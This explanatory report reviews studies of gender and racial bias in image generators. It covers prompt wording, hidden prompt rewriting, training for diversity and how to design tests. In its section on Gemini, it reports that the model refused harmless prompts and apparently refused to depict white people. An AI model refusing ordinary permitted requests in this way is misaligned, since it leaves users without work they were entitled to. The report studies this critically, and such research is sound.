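| German generic masculine | 28% | 17% |
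| English | 28% | 26% |
| German, both forms | 37% | 47% |

Using both the masculine and feminine forms substantially improves FLUX.1's results, but this wording mentions women outright, so it is closer to naming an identity than to stating a principle. FLUX.1 drew 120 men and 25 women with the generic masculine, and 111 men and 99 women with both forms. It mostly added women to the groups instead of replacing men, which fits that explanation.

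In 20 educational and social jobs, writing both the masculine and feminine forms raised FLUX.1's share of women from 40% to 69%. It made no clear difference for DALL-E 3. The researchers generated only one picture per prompt and counted everyone in it separately. Because people in the same picture may resemble one another, the results are less certain than if each person had come from a separate picture.

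### "Ensure diversity"

A user can also ask for diversity directly. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tested this on pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. Their added wording called for a single person, realistic style, no stereotypes, and "diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". They planned ten pictures for each job and wording with each of five generators. The table averages their results over the five jobs:

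| Generator | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity wording | Distance from an even split, plain prompt | Distance from an even split, diversity wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 points | 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 points | 30 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 points | 36 points |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 points | 48 points |

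Across all five generators, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split stayed at about 37 points. The wording mostly replaced one skew with another. Grok-2's software engineers and CEOs went from all men to all women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian.

Raza and colleagues call this overcorrection. Their sample code requests one picture at a time, which may explain it, because the generator can't vary people across a set. If it produces a woman of colour each time to show "diversity", the full set will be as uniform as before. Someone who wants five men and five women may get ten women, although each picture would look reasonable on its own.

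Ten pictures are too few to measure modest changes, but chance can't explain a switch from no women to all women. The study had no placebo wording for comparison, so it can't show which words caused the switch. "Avoid stereotypes" might be enough to make a generator draw a woman as a CEO, and "single person" and "realistic style" may also have affected the pictures.

The wording did not always increase the share of women. In Imagen 4's pictures of nurses, it fell from 100% to 40%, which would suit someone who wants more male nurses. In FLUX.1-dev's pictures of CEOs, it fell from 56% to 33%, further from an even split, though that fall could be due to chance because there were so few pictures.

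Elhosary had mixed results from adding "ensure diversity and inclusion" to DALL-E 3 prompts. With the phrase, a prompt for a poor family in a food line produced people of several apparent races instead of an African family. But in a picture of people fleeing a bombing in a rural area, only two evacuees looked Western and the rest looked African. The added diversity could also be superficial, with traditional African clothes marking some people as different. Elhosary recommends the wording, with caution, as a temporary aid for journalists. The study didn't systematically compare it with neutral prompts, so these examples are useful mainly as a list of things to check.

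*T-DIG* (2026) lets users request variation in a chosen attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. This tells the system that the user wants a varied set of pictures, which the word "diversity" in a prompt for one picture can't do. The request doesn't determine how the people will look, and the researchers warn that the system could produce stereotyped depictions.

### Giving the generator a list

In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) imagined the user as a newspaper editor who needs pictures of different kinds of people but can't retrain the generator. They asked DALL-E 3 to illustrate 200 invented headlines about success, such as one about a school janitor becoming a superintendent. When the prompts didn't mention gender or race, all but three pictures showed men.

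They then gave the generator options and told it to choose one for each picture, with these results:

| Added instruction | Men |
|---|---|
| Choose from a list of two genders | 71% |
| Choose male and female 50% of the time each | 56% |
| Choose from a list of nine races | 54% |
| Balance the nine races | 52% |

Listing "male" and "female" as equal options still produced far more men than women. Stating the proportions helped, and with 200 pictures, 56% is close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference. The starting figure of 98.5% men isn't a fair comparison for any of these results, because the later prompts also asked for one person facing forward in a photographic style. That change could explain some of the fall in the share of men.

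Surprisingly, a list of races produced more women than a list of genders (71% versus 54%), and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Perhaps mentioning race led the system to vary people more generally, whereas a list beginning with "male" made it favor the first option. The researchers didn't test either explanation, for example by reversing the order of the genders. The result shows that wording about one attribute can affect another, as it seemed to in Stable Diffusion in 2022.

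Mentioning race didn't remove stereotypes from the rest of the picture. In one experiment where prompts listed races, or races and genders, 93 of 200 pictures showed a person before and after success in two panels. The person's skin became lighter after success in 14 of those 93 pictures and darker in none. Prompts that listed races also produced mostly medium-brown skin, so listing more races didn't guarantee more varied skin tones.

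*DebiasPI* records the gender or race shown in each picture and removes an option once it has reached its quota. When the researchers asked for 45 women and five men, they got exactly that. The program succeeds where a request for diversity can fail because it keeps track of the whole set. However, a person, rather than the generator, has to decide which groups to include and how many pictures each should get. The method also depends on the generator's ability to draw each group. DALL-E 3 never produced the four palest tones on the Monk scale, even when the researchers asked for mostly light skin.

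### What "feminist" might do

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of adding "feminist" or "intersectional" to an otherwise identical prompt. The results on equality wording can't replace such a test, because a model could respond quite differently to "feminist" than to "irrespective of their gender". The equality phrase states a rule and was very rare in the captions that Bansal and colleagues searched, while "feminist" refers to a political movement with its own history, famous people and symbols.

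The closest evidence on feminist wording comes from Jääskeläinen and colleagues, whose ten pictures for the prompt "a feminist" all showed women. But "feminist" describes the person in that prompt, while in "a feminist photo of a doctor" it describes the photo, and the doctor could be anyone. The study also had no matching prompt without the word, so it can't show what "feminist" changed.

There are at least four plausible effects, each of which would be visible in a different measurement.

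| Hypothesis | What would change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| "Feminist" changes who appears | More of the doctors are women, or their apparent race or age changes | Shares of perceived gender, race and age |
| It changes how women appear | Women treat patients or lead a team instead of posing | Activity, gaze, tools and position, with "woman" in both prompts |
| It adds political content | Placards, slogans, raised fists or crowds appear | Counts of symbols, readable text and people, and whether the picture still shows a doctor |
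| It does nothing | The pictures vary no more than they would with a different seed | All of the above, with enough pictures to detect a change worth caring about |

Adding "feminist" to a prompt would plausibly produce more women, because even words with no literal connection to gender can affect who appears. *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) estimates a word's influence by replacing it with alternatives and counting the people in the resulting pictures. In Stable Diffusion, "sensitive" was associated with women and "lawyer" with men. The same method could give a score for "feminist", but a change in the number of women wouldn't show whether the pictures were less stereotyped, since ten women doctors smiling at the camera would score the same as ten women performing surgery.

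To test whether "feminist" changes how women appear, a researcher would have to put "woman" in both prompts. Otherwise, the average pose could change because the pictures include more women. Chakraborty and colleagues have developed suitable measurements, including whether the person is holding a tool and looking at the camera. If "a feminist photo of a woman doctor" shows more women examining patients than "a photo of a woman doctor" does, the word has changed the portrayal. Many users would probably hope for this effect, but it is the hardest to predict because captions seldom explain what makes a pose feminist.

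Political content seems more likely, judging by what people associate with the word "feminist". *VISTA* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, represents feminism with pictures that include protest marches, historical suffrage photographs, workplaces and symbols. The researchers chose these subjects themselves, so the pictures don't show how a generator responds to the word. But if captions on the web use "feminist" for similar subjects, a generator could learn to draw them.

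Identity words had a similar effect in the early generators that Ungless and colleagues tested. Flags appeared in 15% of the pictures for "latinx" prompts, 12% of those for trans prompts, and a larger share of those for "queer" prompts. Some identity words also made the pictures look less like photographs. "Feminist" might similarly turn a photo into a poster, so a test should also record the picture's style.

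Several of these effects could occur together. Suppose "feminist" in a prompt for a doctor raised the share of women from 30% to 90% by replacing doctors in hospitals with women at a march. Counting only gender would make this look like a success, but a magazine editor who needed a picture of a doctor couldn't use the results. Counting women, placards and recognisable doctors in the same pictures would reveal the problem.

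Showing that the word has no effect takes more pictures than testing the other hypotheses. Ten pictures with "feminist" and ten without could contain the same number of women even if the word raised the share of women by 20 percentage points. *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?* (2024) proposes comparing models by how far an added word shifts the distribution of their pictures. This would also work here if the researcher first measured how much the distribution shifts between two sets made with the same prompt.

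"Intersectional" adds another difficulty because no single face can show how forms of disadvantage interact. A model might draw a woman of colour, a mixed group, a diagram of overlapping circles or a road junction. A test would need to record the number of people in each picture and count combinations such as Black women. Otherwise, a group containing a white woman and a Black man would add to the totals for women and for Black people without including a Black woman.

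The prompt "a feminist, intersectional photo of a surgeon" might produce a picture of a Black woman surgeon operating on a patient, but there is no good evidence on how often. Until someone tests this, it makes sense for a user who wants that picture to describe it directly.

### Prompts based on feminist theory

People can also write prompts based on feminist ideas without using the word "feminist". Foka (2024), in *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, calls one version of this critical prompt engineering. The researcher starts with a theory about how pictures express power, writes prompts that should reveal a bias, and interprets the results. The aim is to expose the generator's biases, not necessarily to get a fairer picture.

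In Foka's main example, two long DALL-E prompts, identical except for the pronouns, described a construction site manager who moves through the building with ease and guides the workers firmly. The woman crouched and looked ahead with determination, rather like a superhero in an action film, while the man stood upright in a formal suit. Foka argues that the woman's theatrical pose makes her look less like a real manager and may repeat the stereotype that women have less authority.

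You could also read the pictures the other way, since the woman looks ready for work on a building site and the man is dressed for an office. Chakraborty and colleagues found that men were more often shown working and women posing, so it isn't obvious which of Foka's two figures is more stereotyped. Foka acknowledges that such interpretations are subjective and depend on the researcher's knowledge of the theory. With only one picture of each manager, the crouch could also be due to the random noise from which the image was generated.

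The example is still useful because it suggests measuring the difference between ordinary competence and exaggerated heroism, which a checklist of smiles, head tilts and tools could easily miss. A researcher could make 100 pictures with each pronoun, ask people who haven't seen the prompts to rate how believable each manager looks, and count the suits and crouching poses. The results would show whether Foka's pair was a coincidence or the close reading had identified a form of presentational bias that earlier audits hadn't looked for.

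But theory-led prompts can introduce their own associations. In another experiment, Foka replaced a plain request for a housekeeper's face with a description of someone whose face shows the resilience and dignity of "a lifetime of domestic labor". Foka took inspiration for the new prompt from Kehinde Wiley, who paints Black people in the heroic poses of European portraits. DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all drew elderly people of colour, and Stable Diffusion drew only women.

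The pictures conveyed dignity but lacked the vibrancy and sense of power in Wiley's paintings. Foka suggests that the word "lifetime" probably explains why the people were old, although the prompt didn't ask for old people. Their race is harder to explain by the wording. Running the prompt without "a lifetime of" would show whether the models also draw younger housekeepers as people of colour.

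## When the product adds diversity on the user's behalf

Users can specify a surgeon's race and gender, but many will just type "a surgeon". The product's language model might then expand the request to "a Black woman surgeon in her fifties", and the user may see only the finished picture. Companies have tried to make their default images more varied without showing users the changes, and one attempt went so badly that Google had to pause the feature.

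### How the hidden step works

The developer writes a system prompt, which the product attaches to each request. A language model receives it with the user's words, writes a longer description and passes that to the image generator. A developer who wants varied people can ask for them in the system prompt. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) quote an alleged leak of DALL-E's instructions, which told the language model to state every person's descent and gender in direct terms.

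A rewrite can also add a stereotype that nobody intended. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, a language model expanded 256 prompts that named only a job. "A credit analyst" became a young woman in her late twenties, "an agricultural scientist" became a middle-aged man with a neat beard and glasses, and "a home health aide" became a woman in her late forties. The image generator then had explicit details to follow that the user's prompt had left open.

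Some systems never write out the longer description. In Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, two openly available generators, a language model processes the system prompt and the user's prompt together, and the image network uses the resulting numbers directly, so even someone with full access to the system has no rewritten prompt to check.

### OpenAI's corrections

As an early safety measure, OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that models trained on the filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women, so the company developed a way to offset the effect.

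Later in 2022, OpenAI added a correction for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That could mean a rise from 1% of users to 12%, or from 8% to 96%, and neither would show that the pictures matched the world's population. OpenAI said the technique worked "at the system level", which could mean rewriting the prompt or something else. It left a considerable skew, since Fraser and colleagues still got mostly men from DALL-E 2 in October 2022.

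OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) introduced a generator that followed descriptions more closely and worked as a component of ChatGPT. This gave prompt rewriting more influence over the image, because ChatGPT could write a detailed description and DALL·E 3 would draw most of it. But if the allegedly leaked instruction was genuine, the product didn't always follow it. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person", none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity or gender.

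It is harder to tell what the companies do now. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that reasons about a basic prompt before drawing, and that reasoning could easily include deciding who appears. But the pictures show little sign of a strong correction. DeepFace labelled nearly all the figures in Balestri's tests of both companies' January 2026 models as white. *IMPLICIT-Bench* later found stereotyped defaults in newer models from both companies. These results can't separate the image model's own defaults from the effects of a hidden rewriter.

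### Gemini's false history

Google began letting its Gemini app generate images of people in early February 2024 and paused the feature about three weeks later. Users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the app had apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

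In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president apologised for pictures that were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024). He denied that the company had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group or to misrepresent history. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that he described two faults. Google had tried to make the app show varied people but hadn't made exceptions for prompts where variety was clearly wrong. The model had also become much too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

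A product that applies one rule to every prompt could easily produce the first fault. "A soldier" and "a German soldier in 1943" both leave race unstated, but the date and country in the second prompt are strong evidence of who should appear. A correction that checks only for a missing racial term will treat the two prompts alike.

Making an exception for history can be difficult. Shaw and colleagues point out that the musical *Hamilton* won acclaim for casting people of colour as America's Founding Fathers. Someone designing a poster for a similar production might type the same prompt as a teacher preparing a worksheet, and the product can't infer from the prompt alone which picture each wants. The teacher's need for accuracy is a good reason to make the historically accurate picture the default.

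### Replacing the default instructions

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) also tested how much default system prompts affect the pictures. Its benchmark contains 1,024 prompts, from bare job titles to long descriptions, with ten pictures for each. The bias score is 0 if every group has an equal share and 1 if everyone belongs to the same group. An even split of men and women would still score 0.5 on gender, because the scale has a third gender category.

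Removing the system prompt reduced the average score only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. Default instructions therefore explain little of the skew that users see, although the same researchers found that they can strengthen stereotypes in the encoded text.

The researchers' method, FairPro, generates a new system prompt for each request. The language model identifies stereotypes that might appear in response to the user's prompt and writes an instruction to avoid them. The system then encodes the original prompt with that instruction. The image network stays the same. FairPro is supposed to vary only what the user left open, so "a male art teacher" remains a man but his ethnicity can change.

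These are the bias scores for prompts that named only a job:

| Method | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A general instruction to be fair made both generators slightly worse. Rewriting the user's prompt did little, perhaps because the rewrites were sometimes vague. One turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which doesn't specify anything about the person.

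FairPro did best, but the improvement was modest. Across the benchmark, Qwen-Image's gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. If every set of pictures had the same mix of men and women, that would be a change from about 95:5 to 87:13. The age score barely changed. FairPro added about 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's, which isn't a serious obstacle. A bigger concern is that the scores are best when every group has an equal share, and tests built around modern jobs reveal little about how FairPro would handle a prompt for a medieval king.

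### Language models as prompt modifiers

Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had more success rewriting the user's prompt. He had four language models turn each of 41 prompts into four new ones, one per picture. The language model can then plan the whole set, which avoids a problem with asking for "diversity" in a single prompt.

The table shows his results for 14 jobs with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where each set had four pictures.

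| Prompt writer | Sets without the less common gender | People who did not appear white |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 12 of 14 | 25% |
| ChatGPT | 1 of 14 | 57% |
| Claude | 0 of 14 | 54% |
| Mistral | 2 of 14 | 56% |
| Llama | 7 of 14 | 48% |

ChatGPT and Claude usually described particular people. Llama and Mistral were more likely to add the word "diverse" without describing anyone, and some rewrites replaced one person with "a diverse group". None of the language models accounted for "an emotional person" producing mostly images of women, so they varied age and ethnicity but did much less to vary gender.

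The rewriters also chose the gender mix. Most specified two men and two women for doctors, but no more than one woman among four soldiers. Peinl thinks this is reasonable, since women are just over half of Germany's doctors. But the same approach would make one in four firefighters a woman, when women make up under 3% of the country's professional firefighters. Whether that is a fair correction or a distortion depends on the reference distribution, which the language model picks in this setup without the user being shown it.

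Peinl included five historical prompts of the kind that had embarrassed Google. The language models mostly handled them correctly, but Mistral wrote prompts for three female kings of England, and ChatGPT wrote one for a female pope. Long, specific prompts caused more trouble. The models flagged the gun in a prompt for a soldier with a gun, and Mistral made all four soldiers women. Five prompts of each type are too few to estimate an error rate, but the problems with specific prompts seem easier to avoid, because a product could leave a prompt alone when the user has already described the person.

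Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images*, tested prompt rewriting with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and a Stability AI model. GPT-4o rewrote 100 short prompts about nationalities, jobs and adjectives. It also checked the pictures against a list of possible stereotypes, including gender, clothing, props and background, and the score was the share of items on the list for which it found a stereotype. With the rewritten prompts, the average score fell by 61% for nationalities, 69% for jobs and 51% for adjectives.

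The people in the images were less varied than those figures suggest. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of in a studio, and "a dietitian" still produced only women. Changing the clothes and setting was enough to improve the score. Using GPT-4o both to rewrite the prompts and to judge the results could also make the results look better than they were, although two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels and found about 88% accurate.

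Rewriting prompts to remove stereotypes sometimes produced pictures that no longer showed what the user had asked for. The rewritten prompt for "a Bangladeshi person" described someone confident and smartly dressed in a city. That description fits many Bangladeshis, but it also fits people almost anywhere, and some of the new pictures had little to do with Bangladesh. The score for "a felon" fell from 0.77 to 0.33, partly because the new pictures matched the request less closely.

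### What users expected to see

Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in the US. Participants described or sketched what they expected from a prompt before seeing the pictures, and often found the stereotyped images closer to what they had imagined. One participant, asked about a Bangladeshi person, expected dark skin and facial hair and said she would probably accept a picture with those features and matching clothes.

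The participants then compared original and rewritten sets without knowing that AI had made them. They preferred the rewritten set in 72 of 153 comparisons and the original in 66, with no clear preference in the other 15. A small group of volunteers can't represent users in general, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will welcome a correction once they see it. A picture that matches people's expectations isn't necessarily accurate either, since they may have formed those expectations from years of similar images. One participant first thought that the Western-looking women produced by the prompt "a beautiful person" matched his idea of beauty, then preferred the more varied set when he saw it.

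### Knowing which stereotype to correct

A rewriter can't counter a stereotype it doesn't predict. *IMPLICIT-Bench* measured how much this matters by giving correction methods different amounts of help on its neutral prompts. Some versions got no hint, some retrieved the closest match from a collection of known stereotypes, and some received the exact stereotype. With no hint, the rewriter turned the prompt about a mover into one about "a professional mover" in work clothes. When given the stereotype that movers are male, it added "regardless of gender".

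The researchers also tried steering, which changes the prompt's encoding instead of its wording. They encoded "a woman mover" and "a man mover" as numbers, took the difference, and added twice that difference to the encoded neutral prompt.

They scored each picture from 0 to 5 for stereotyping and checked whether it still fitted the neutral prompt:

combined score = 100 × average of [fit × (1 − stereotype score ÷ 5)]

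Fit is 1 if the picture matches the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. A matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 therefore gets 60 points, while a picture of the wrong scene gets 0.

| Method with Qwen-Image | Stereotype score | Pictures that fit the prompt | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.39 | 87.5% | (starts at 27.4) |
| Rewriting without a hint | 3.01 | 76.4% | −0.8 |
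| Rewriting after a search | 2.85 | 77.1% | +2.9 |
| Rewriting with the exact stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | +8.6 |
| Steering with the exact stereotype | 1.99 | 67.5% | +9.5 |

The best method improved the score by 9.5 points when told the stereotype, but no method gained more than 2.9 when it had to find the stereotype itself. Even 2.9 is optimistic, because the collection it searched always contained the right stereotype, which the search picked 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the right stereotype, every method did worse than making no correction. For a prompt about an army commander, the relevant contrast was between intimidating and kind, but the search returned one between smart and scruffy clothes.

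Steering had a small lead over rewriting, but almost a third of its pictures no longer fitted the prompt. When the researchers rescored a sample with a different judge, the methods that were given the exact stereotype still reduced stereotyping, but none significantly improved the combined score.

A high score on this test wouldn't guarantee variety either. If a generator switched from always drawing movers as men to always drawing them as women, its stereotype score would improve dramatically, even though every set of images would still show only one gender.

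### Training the generator to vary

Developers can instead change the generator so that ordinary prompts produce more varied people. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this by rewarding sets of pictures. During training, CLIP scored every picture on how well it matched each of five perceived racial categories: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino. The reward for a set was:

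set reward = sum over categories of the highest score for that category in the set

Only the best match in each category counts, so a second white face in a set adds almost nothing to the reward, while the first Black face adds a lot. If each set has five pictures, raising a group's overall share from 2% to 7% increases its chance of appearing at least once from about 10% to 30%. Raising a group's share from 60% to 65% increases that chance by only half a percentage point. With clear-cut categories, the reward is highest when all groups have equal shares.

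Onoda and colleagues tested the trained models by generating 16 pictures for each of 200 jobs that weren't in the training prompts. They used a fairness score on which 1 means all groups have equal shares and 0 means everyone belongs to one group. When FairFace classified the faces, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 0.494 to 0.771. If white people were the only overrepresented group, that rise would mean their share fell from about 60% to 38%. Picture quality stayed about the same. The gain was smaller but still clear in FLUX.1-dev.

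These scores pool all the jobs, so they don't show how uneven the results for individual jobs remained. All five groups appeared in only 19% of the 16-picture sets, up from 9% before training. If the generator gave every group an equal chance, all five would appear in 86% of sets.

Training FLUX.1-dev on prompts that named jobs improved the gender balance of the workers it generated. Training on prompts for a person, with no job mentioned, didn't help because the two kinds of prompt produced images that leaned towards opposite genders.

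This approach avoids the delay a rewriter adds and doesn't depend on a language model to anticipate each stereotype. But the developers still have to choose the categories and the target in advance, and all the evidence comes from automated judges. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares don't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group, so this training could repeat Gemini's mistake.

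### Letting users choose

Shaw and colleagues tested an interface that shows users competing interpretations of their prompt before generating any images. They call it agonistic, after a school of political thought that treats open disagreement as a healthy part of democracy. The system searches Wikipedia for pages related to the prompt and uses their editing history to find the most disputed ones. A language model then turns these disputes into possible pictures, each with a source and a reason. The user picks one, and then the generator makes images.

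In a lab study, 29 people used the agonistic interface and three others to build collages about a subject of their choice. One of the others secretly rewrote prompts with the allegedly leaked DALL-E instruction. Participants mentioned diversity as a reason for adding a picture 48% of the time with the agonistic interface and 28% with the hidden rewrites. They said the picture expanded their original idea 21% of the time with the first and 7% with the second. They tended to reject the hidden additions as inaccurate or inauthentic.

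The study measured reflection, so it doesn't show that the agonistic interface produces fewer stereotypes. People making a collage for researchers also have more patience than someone who needs a picture for a slide in five minutes.

*T-DIG* requires less of the user. Someone who requests "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" first sees an ordinary set of pictures, then can ask for variation in "people's ethnicity", the laptops or the camera angle. A language model writes a different prompt for each picture in the next set. With four open generators, this increased variety in the requested feature by an average of 2.3 times, while the pictures' match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The method also works with closed products because it changes only the prompts.

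In a trial with 58 people, 89% found it more useful to ask for variations than to accept the ordinary pictures. But the trial covered every kind of variation, so it wasn't a test of stereotypes. People who don't notice that everyone in the first set looks alike, or don't care enough to change it, still get the default pictures.

### For and against hidden correction

The main argument for correcting defaults is that a better default reaches everyone who leaves the identity open, while an optional tool helps only the people who use it. The product also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, so leaving the default uncorrected isn't neutral if it produces a white man nearly every time.

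The objection about accuracy is strongest when the prompt refers to real people or events. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier can mislead a viewer about what happened, while a varied set of surgeons doesn't misinform anyone about a particular surgeon. Companies could reduce such errors by adding diversity only to generic requests and leaving historical or detailed ones alone. Peinl's female pope suggests that even capable language models would sometimes misjudge which requests are generic.

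Consent is a separate issue, because people can reasonably object to a hidden change even if they like the picture. They can't reverse an instruction they don't know about, and they may blame their own wording for the result. Shaw and colleagues argue that changing users' requests without involving them can seem patronising. Secrecy also makes a product harder for outsiders to audit. Peinl tested only open generators partly because commercial ones often have a built-in prompt rewriter.

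Showing users the final prompt and letting them edit or switch off the additions would answer much of this objection while keeping the varied default. Peinl doubts that users want to read a language model's analysis of their possible biases, and he is probably right, but a short note such as "added: woman, fifties" needn't sound like a lecture. If the company makes the correction in the generator's training instead of by rewriting prompts, there are no added words to show, and it can only tell users what mix it aimed for.

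## How to test a change of wording

A reader could test the effect of the word "feminist" with 20 occupations and an openly available generator. The main experiment needs 3,200 pictures per generator. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Qwen-Image took about 48 seconds per picture on a single data-centre chip, so 3,200 pictures would take about 43 hours.

### Six versions of each prompt

Every occupation gets the same six versions of its prompt. For a plumber, they might be:

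| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A photo of a plumber |
| Placebo | An environmentalist photo of a plumber |
| Equality | A photo of a plumber, as anyone can be a plumber irrespective of gender |
| Feminist | A feminist photo of a plumber |
| Intersectional | An intersectional photo of a plumber |
| Named identities | A photo of a Black woman plumber |

The test includes a placebo because any added phrase can change a picture. A phrase about honesty seemed to do so when Bansal and colleagues tested equality wording. The most important comparison is therefore between "feminist" and its placebo, not between "feminist" and the neutral prompt.

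"Environmentalist" is a good placebo because it also refers to a political movement with marches and slogans. If placards appear with both the tested word and the placebo, the cause is probably political language in general. "Environmentalist" could have its own association with women or men, so half of the placebo prompts can use "pacifist" instead. The equality wording is much longer and needs a longer placebo, such as "as anyone can be a plumber irrespective of the day of the week".

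The neutral prompt should run twice, with different seeds. Any difference between the two neutral sets is noise, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to mean anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The prompts that name an identity check whether the test can detect a real difference. If "a Black woman plumber" doesn't produce more women than "a plumber", either the generator can't follow the request or the labels are wrong. With two neutral sets and two placebo sets, the six versions make eight sets of 400 pictures.

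Each version also needs several phrasings, because Balestri got very different results even from near-synonyms. Four would be enough: "a photo of a plumber", "a photo of one plumber", and the same two with "at work" added. Asking for one person discourages group pictures. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of grammatical gender, asked for one person in all four of its templates, with phrases such as "just one person". But the word "feminist" might lead the generator to draw a crowd, so half of the phrasings should leave the number of people open.

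"Feminist" should always describe the photo, not the plumber.

The occupations should have clear titles, and the share of women in their pictures should have room to change. If a generator already draws women in 99% of its pictures of nurses, no wording can raise that share much. A small pilot can identify such jobs, but its pictures shouldn't count towards the results, because some of the jobs chosen for looking stereotyped in the pilot will have looked that way partly by chance. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the average lean of about 300 selected scenes fell from 1.73 to 1.20 when the researchers made new pictures.

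### Seeds, settings and records

Five seeds for each of the four phrasings give 20 pictures per occupation in each set. In an open model, all the versions should use the same seeds, apart from the second neutral set. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) used about 46 million pictures made from 1,024 seeds and found that, with the same seed, a small change to the prompt left the main object roughly the same size and in the same place. Some seeds also tended to produce greyscale pictures or borders whatever the prompt. Matching the seeds keeps these quirks from looking like effects of the wording.

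However, matched seeds don't guarantee that two pictures will show the same person. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that pictures made from the same noise and similar prompts tend to share pose, colour and composition, but not necessarily content. A trivial change in wording could therefore turn a man into a woman, which is another reason to include a placebo.

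Each job should have its own seeds. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds for every job. If one of those seeds tended to produce images of women, it might do so in all 20 jobs, and the results for different jobs would be less independent than they seem.

Closed products may not let researchers control the starting noise through the seed. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, the seed controlled the noise only for the open models, while for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 it just made each request different. Researchers can still match pictures from such products by occupation and phrasing.

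Guidance and the number of steps must stay the same throughout the test. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to get steadier scores, because that also changes the model's behaviour. Raising an image generator's guidance to get more uniform pictures would be the same mistake, because guidance affects how many women appear.

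The researcher should test several generators from different companies and analyse each one separately. For every request, the researcher should record the date, time, settings and exact model name. "OpenAI's image generator" could mean more than one model, because OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for programmers lists both gpt-image-2.5-sunburst and gpt-image-2.5-flare.

Sending the requests in random order protects the comparison if a company updates its product halfway through, because the update will affect every version of the prompt. A second batch a few weeks later, like the one Weinmann and colleagues made, tests whether the result lasts.

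### Outcomes and blind labelling

The researcher should choose the outcomes before making any pictures, and ideally publish the choice.

| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Perceived gender, race and age of each person |
| Portrayal | Working or posing, looking at the camera, holding a tool, smiling |
| Scene | Placards and other text, number of people, workplace or elsewhere, photo or poster |
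| Prompt match | Whether a viewer can recognise a plumber |

A test needs one main outcome, and the share of women is the obvious choice. A pilot can show whether the other measures vary enough to be useful. Weinmann and colleagues planned to count smiles, but the count varied too little to be useful.

A test should record whether each image shows what the prompt asked for, because this can reverse the result. Suppose 100 neutral prompts produce 20 women plumbers and 80 men plumbers. With "feminist" added, 100 prompts produce 15 women plumbers, 45 men plumbers and 40 women at a march. The number of women rises from 20 to 55, but the number of women plumbers falls from 20 to 15.

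| Measure | Neutral | Feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Women in all pictures | 20% | 55% |
| Women among recognisable plumbers | 20% | 25% |
| Requests that produced a woman plumber | 20% | 15% |

*IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends checking whether pictures match the prompt before scoring them for bias, and reporting how many pass. That is sensible for comparing generators, but a change of wording can also change how many pictures pass, so the results should include all three measures.

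The portrayal test, which puts "woman" in every prompt, needs its own neutral, short placebo and feminist sets, or another 1,200 pictures per generator.

The people who label the pictures should see them in random order, without the prompts. A placard in a picture could still reveal the prompt's wording, so one group can label gender from pictures cropped to the person while another group records the scene.

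Concrete questions work better than asking how stereotyped a picture is. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, two AI judges rated a picture of a mover becoming stronger from heavy lifting. On a scale from 0 to 5, one gave it 5 and the other gave it 0. On a simpler task, two judges chose between two descriptions or answered "neither". They agreed on 77% of the pictures and chose opposite descriptions for only 0.8%.

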